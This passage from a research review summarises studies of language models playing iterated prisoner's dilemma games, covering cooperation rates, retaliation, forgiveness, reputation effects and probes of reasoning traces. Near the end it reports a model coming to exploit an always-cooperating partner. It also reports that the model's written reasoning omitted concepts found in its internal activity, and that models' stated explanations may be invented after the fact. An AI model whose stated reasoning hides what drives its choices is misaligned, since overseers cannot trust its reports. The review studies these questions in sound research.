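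The two middle columns distinguish conditional cooperation from constant defection. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 Nano nearly always defected after a partner defected, but only Claude and Gemini usually cooperated after a partner cooperated. Unlike a reciprocator, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less often after a partner cooperated (14.3% of the time) than after a partner defected (22.2%).

Affonso describes Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders similar to grim trigger, because they cooperated after less than 3% of defections, compared with 4% to 9% for Claude models. This measure cannot distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat, because both strategies defect immediately after a partner defects and would score 0%. They differ in that only tit-for-tat cooperates again once its partner has resumed cooperating.

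The last round is more revealing because nobody can reward or punish what happens there, so a selfish player should defect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round 9 and then never in round 10, which suggests that it had cooperated earlier to encourage cooperation in later rounds. Claude's cooperation in the last round cannot have had that purpose, but Affonso notes that the model may not have reasoned backward from the end of the game.

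Cooperation also changed greatly between model generations. It fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A test of one version may therefore not predict well how its successor will behave. Each frontier model played each fixed opponent only once per game, so its individual figures are imprecise.

Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, used four measures that together distinguish exploitation from self-defense:

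- Troublemaking is defecting against a partner who always cooperates.
- Exploitability is cooperating with a partner who always defects.
- Forgiveness is cooperating with a random partner who has just returned to cooperation.
- Retaliation is defecting after a random partner's defection.

Researchers tested Mistral Nemo, a small open model, and altered its internal activity to make it act more like a person with a particular trait. When they made it more agreeable, the typical troublemaking rate fell to 0 and the forgiveness rate rose from 0 to 0.75. But retaliation fell from 1 to 0.25 and exploitability rose from 0 to 0.44. The model had moved toward unconditional cooperation rather than tit-for-tat, a difference that its cooperation rate alone would not have shown.

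The original model's forgiveness and retaliation rates are harder to interpret because its partner in those tests played at random. A player that always defects would also have a forgiveness rate of 0 and a retaliation rate of 1, and a selfish player should always defect against a random partner.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners that were either generous or extortionate. They first told the models that the partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. They cooperated in 61.9% of rounds when the partner had a cooperative reputation and 41.5% when it had a competitive one.

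These models adjusted to their partners. But over a long game, a selfish player does best by cooperating with a generous partner of this kind, so the 91.2% does not show that the models would refrain from exploiting a partner when they could profit from it. A selfish player would also do best by cooperating with the extortionist, as in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues. The models mostly refused, but they may have been rejecting unfair treatment or simply copying their partner's defections.

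The last round again helped to separate the models. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not if the partner had a bad one.

To check whether the models understood their choices, de Melo and colleagues added a game in which a player always does better by cooperating. The three newer models cooperated every time, but three older ones, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, did so only about 60% of the time. Since defecting in this game hurt the defector, some of the older models' defections in the prisoner's dilemma may also have come from confusion.

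Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, matched language models against 240 classical strategies and sometimes changed the opponent's strategy mid-game. One of their measures scores agents higher for cooperating with cooperative opponents and defecting against uncooperative ones, so it captures conditional cooperation better than a simple count of cooperative moves. Their measure of forgiveness is the share of defections that a player immediately answers with cooperation, so an unconditional cooperator would get a perfect score.

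Switching the partner's strategy during play is a promising way to test whether an agent responds to what its partner does now or keeps acting on an old impression. In one paper, the best model adapted after 3.7 rounds on average and people after 5.4. But only ten people took part, and the paper elsewhere describes people as faster, so it provides little evidence about whether models or people adapt better.

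### Stated reasons and reasoning traces

A player's explanation can suggest the reason for an ambiguous action, such as whether a defection was a punishment, a mistake or an attempt at exploitation. But people and language models do not always do what they say they will. Anwar and Georgalos found that speakers who had promised to cooperate if their partner did kept their word in 94% to 98% of cases. Speakers who had threatened to punish defection did so in only half of the 108 cases where their partner defected. A stated threat is therefore weak evidence of how someone would respond to a defection.

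Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 explanations from the models in their tournaments. The explanations often included reasoning about how long the game might last and what strategy the opponent was using, and Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning influenced the models' decisions. De Melo and colleagues are more cautious about such explanations, because a model may generate a plausible reason after the fact instead of describing how it made its choice.

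*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined reasoning more directly. The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 250 games against five fixed opponents. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but they told the model only that there was a 70% chance of another round. At each sentence of the model's written reasoning, they measured its prediction of which opponent it faced and how likely it was to defect.

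The model came to exploit a partner who always cooperated. Its average probability of defecting rose from 0.60 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the last ten. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in every remaining round. After identifying the partner as an unconditional cooperator in its reasoning, it soon chose to defect.

Against tit-for-tat, the model also defected more as the game went on, but often for a different reason. Cooperating would have earned it the highest long-term payoff, but it misidentified the opponent in almost half of the rounds, increasingly mistaking tit-for-tat for a constant defector as mutual defections accumulated. The actions alone might have suggested the same intent in both cases, but the model's reasoning shows that it was exploiting the other opponent and was often mistaken about tit-for-tat. Grim trigger was also hard to identify,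 because it looks like always-cooperate until the first defection, after which the model could no longer restore cooperation.

The model's written reasoning was incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a technique that estimates which words a model's internal activity is preparing it to produce. In one round against tit-for-tat, the technique detected words related to exploitation 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model first wrote about being exploited. It also detected other concepts that never appeared in the written reasoning for that round.

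Such words do not directly reveal intent, because a model may represent "exploit" whether it plans to exploit its partner or fears being exploited. The instructions also matter. This model was told that its opponent was fixed and was asked to consider its own long-run interest, and it might treat a partner differently if it were also asked to consider the partner's payoff.
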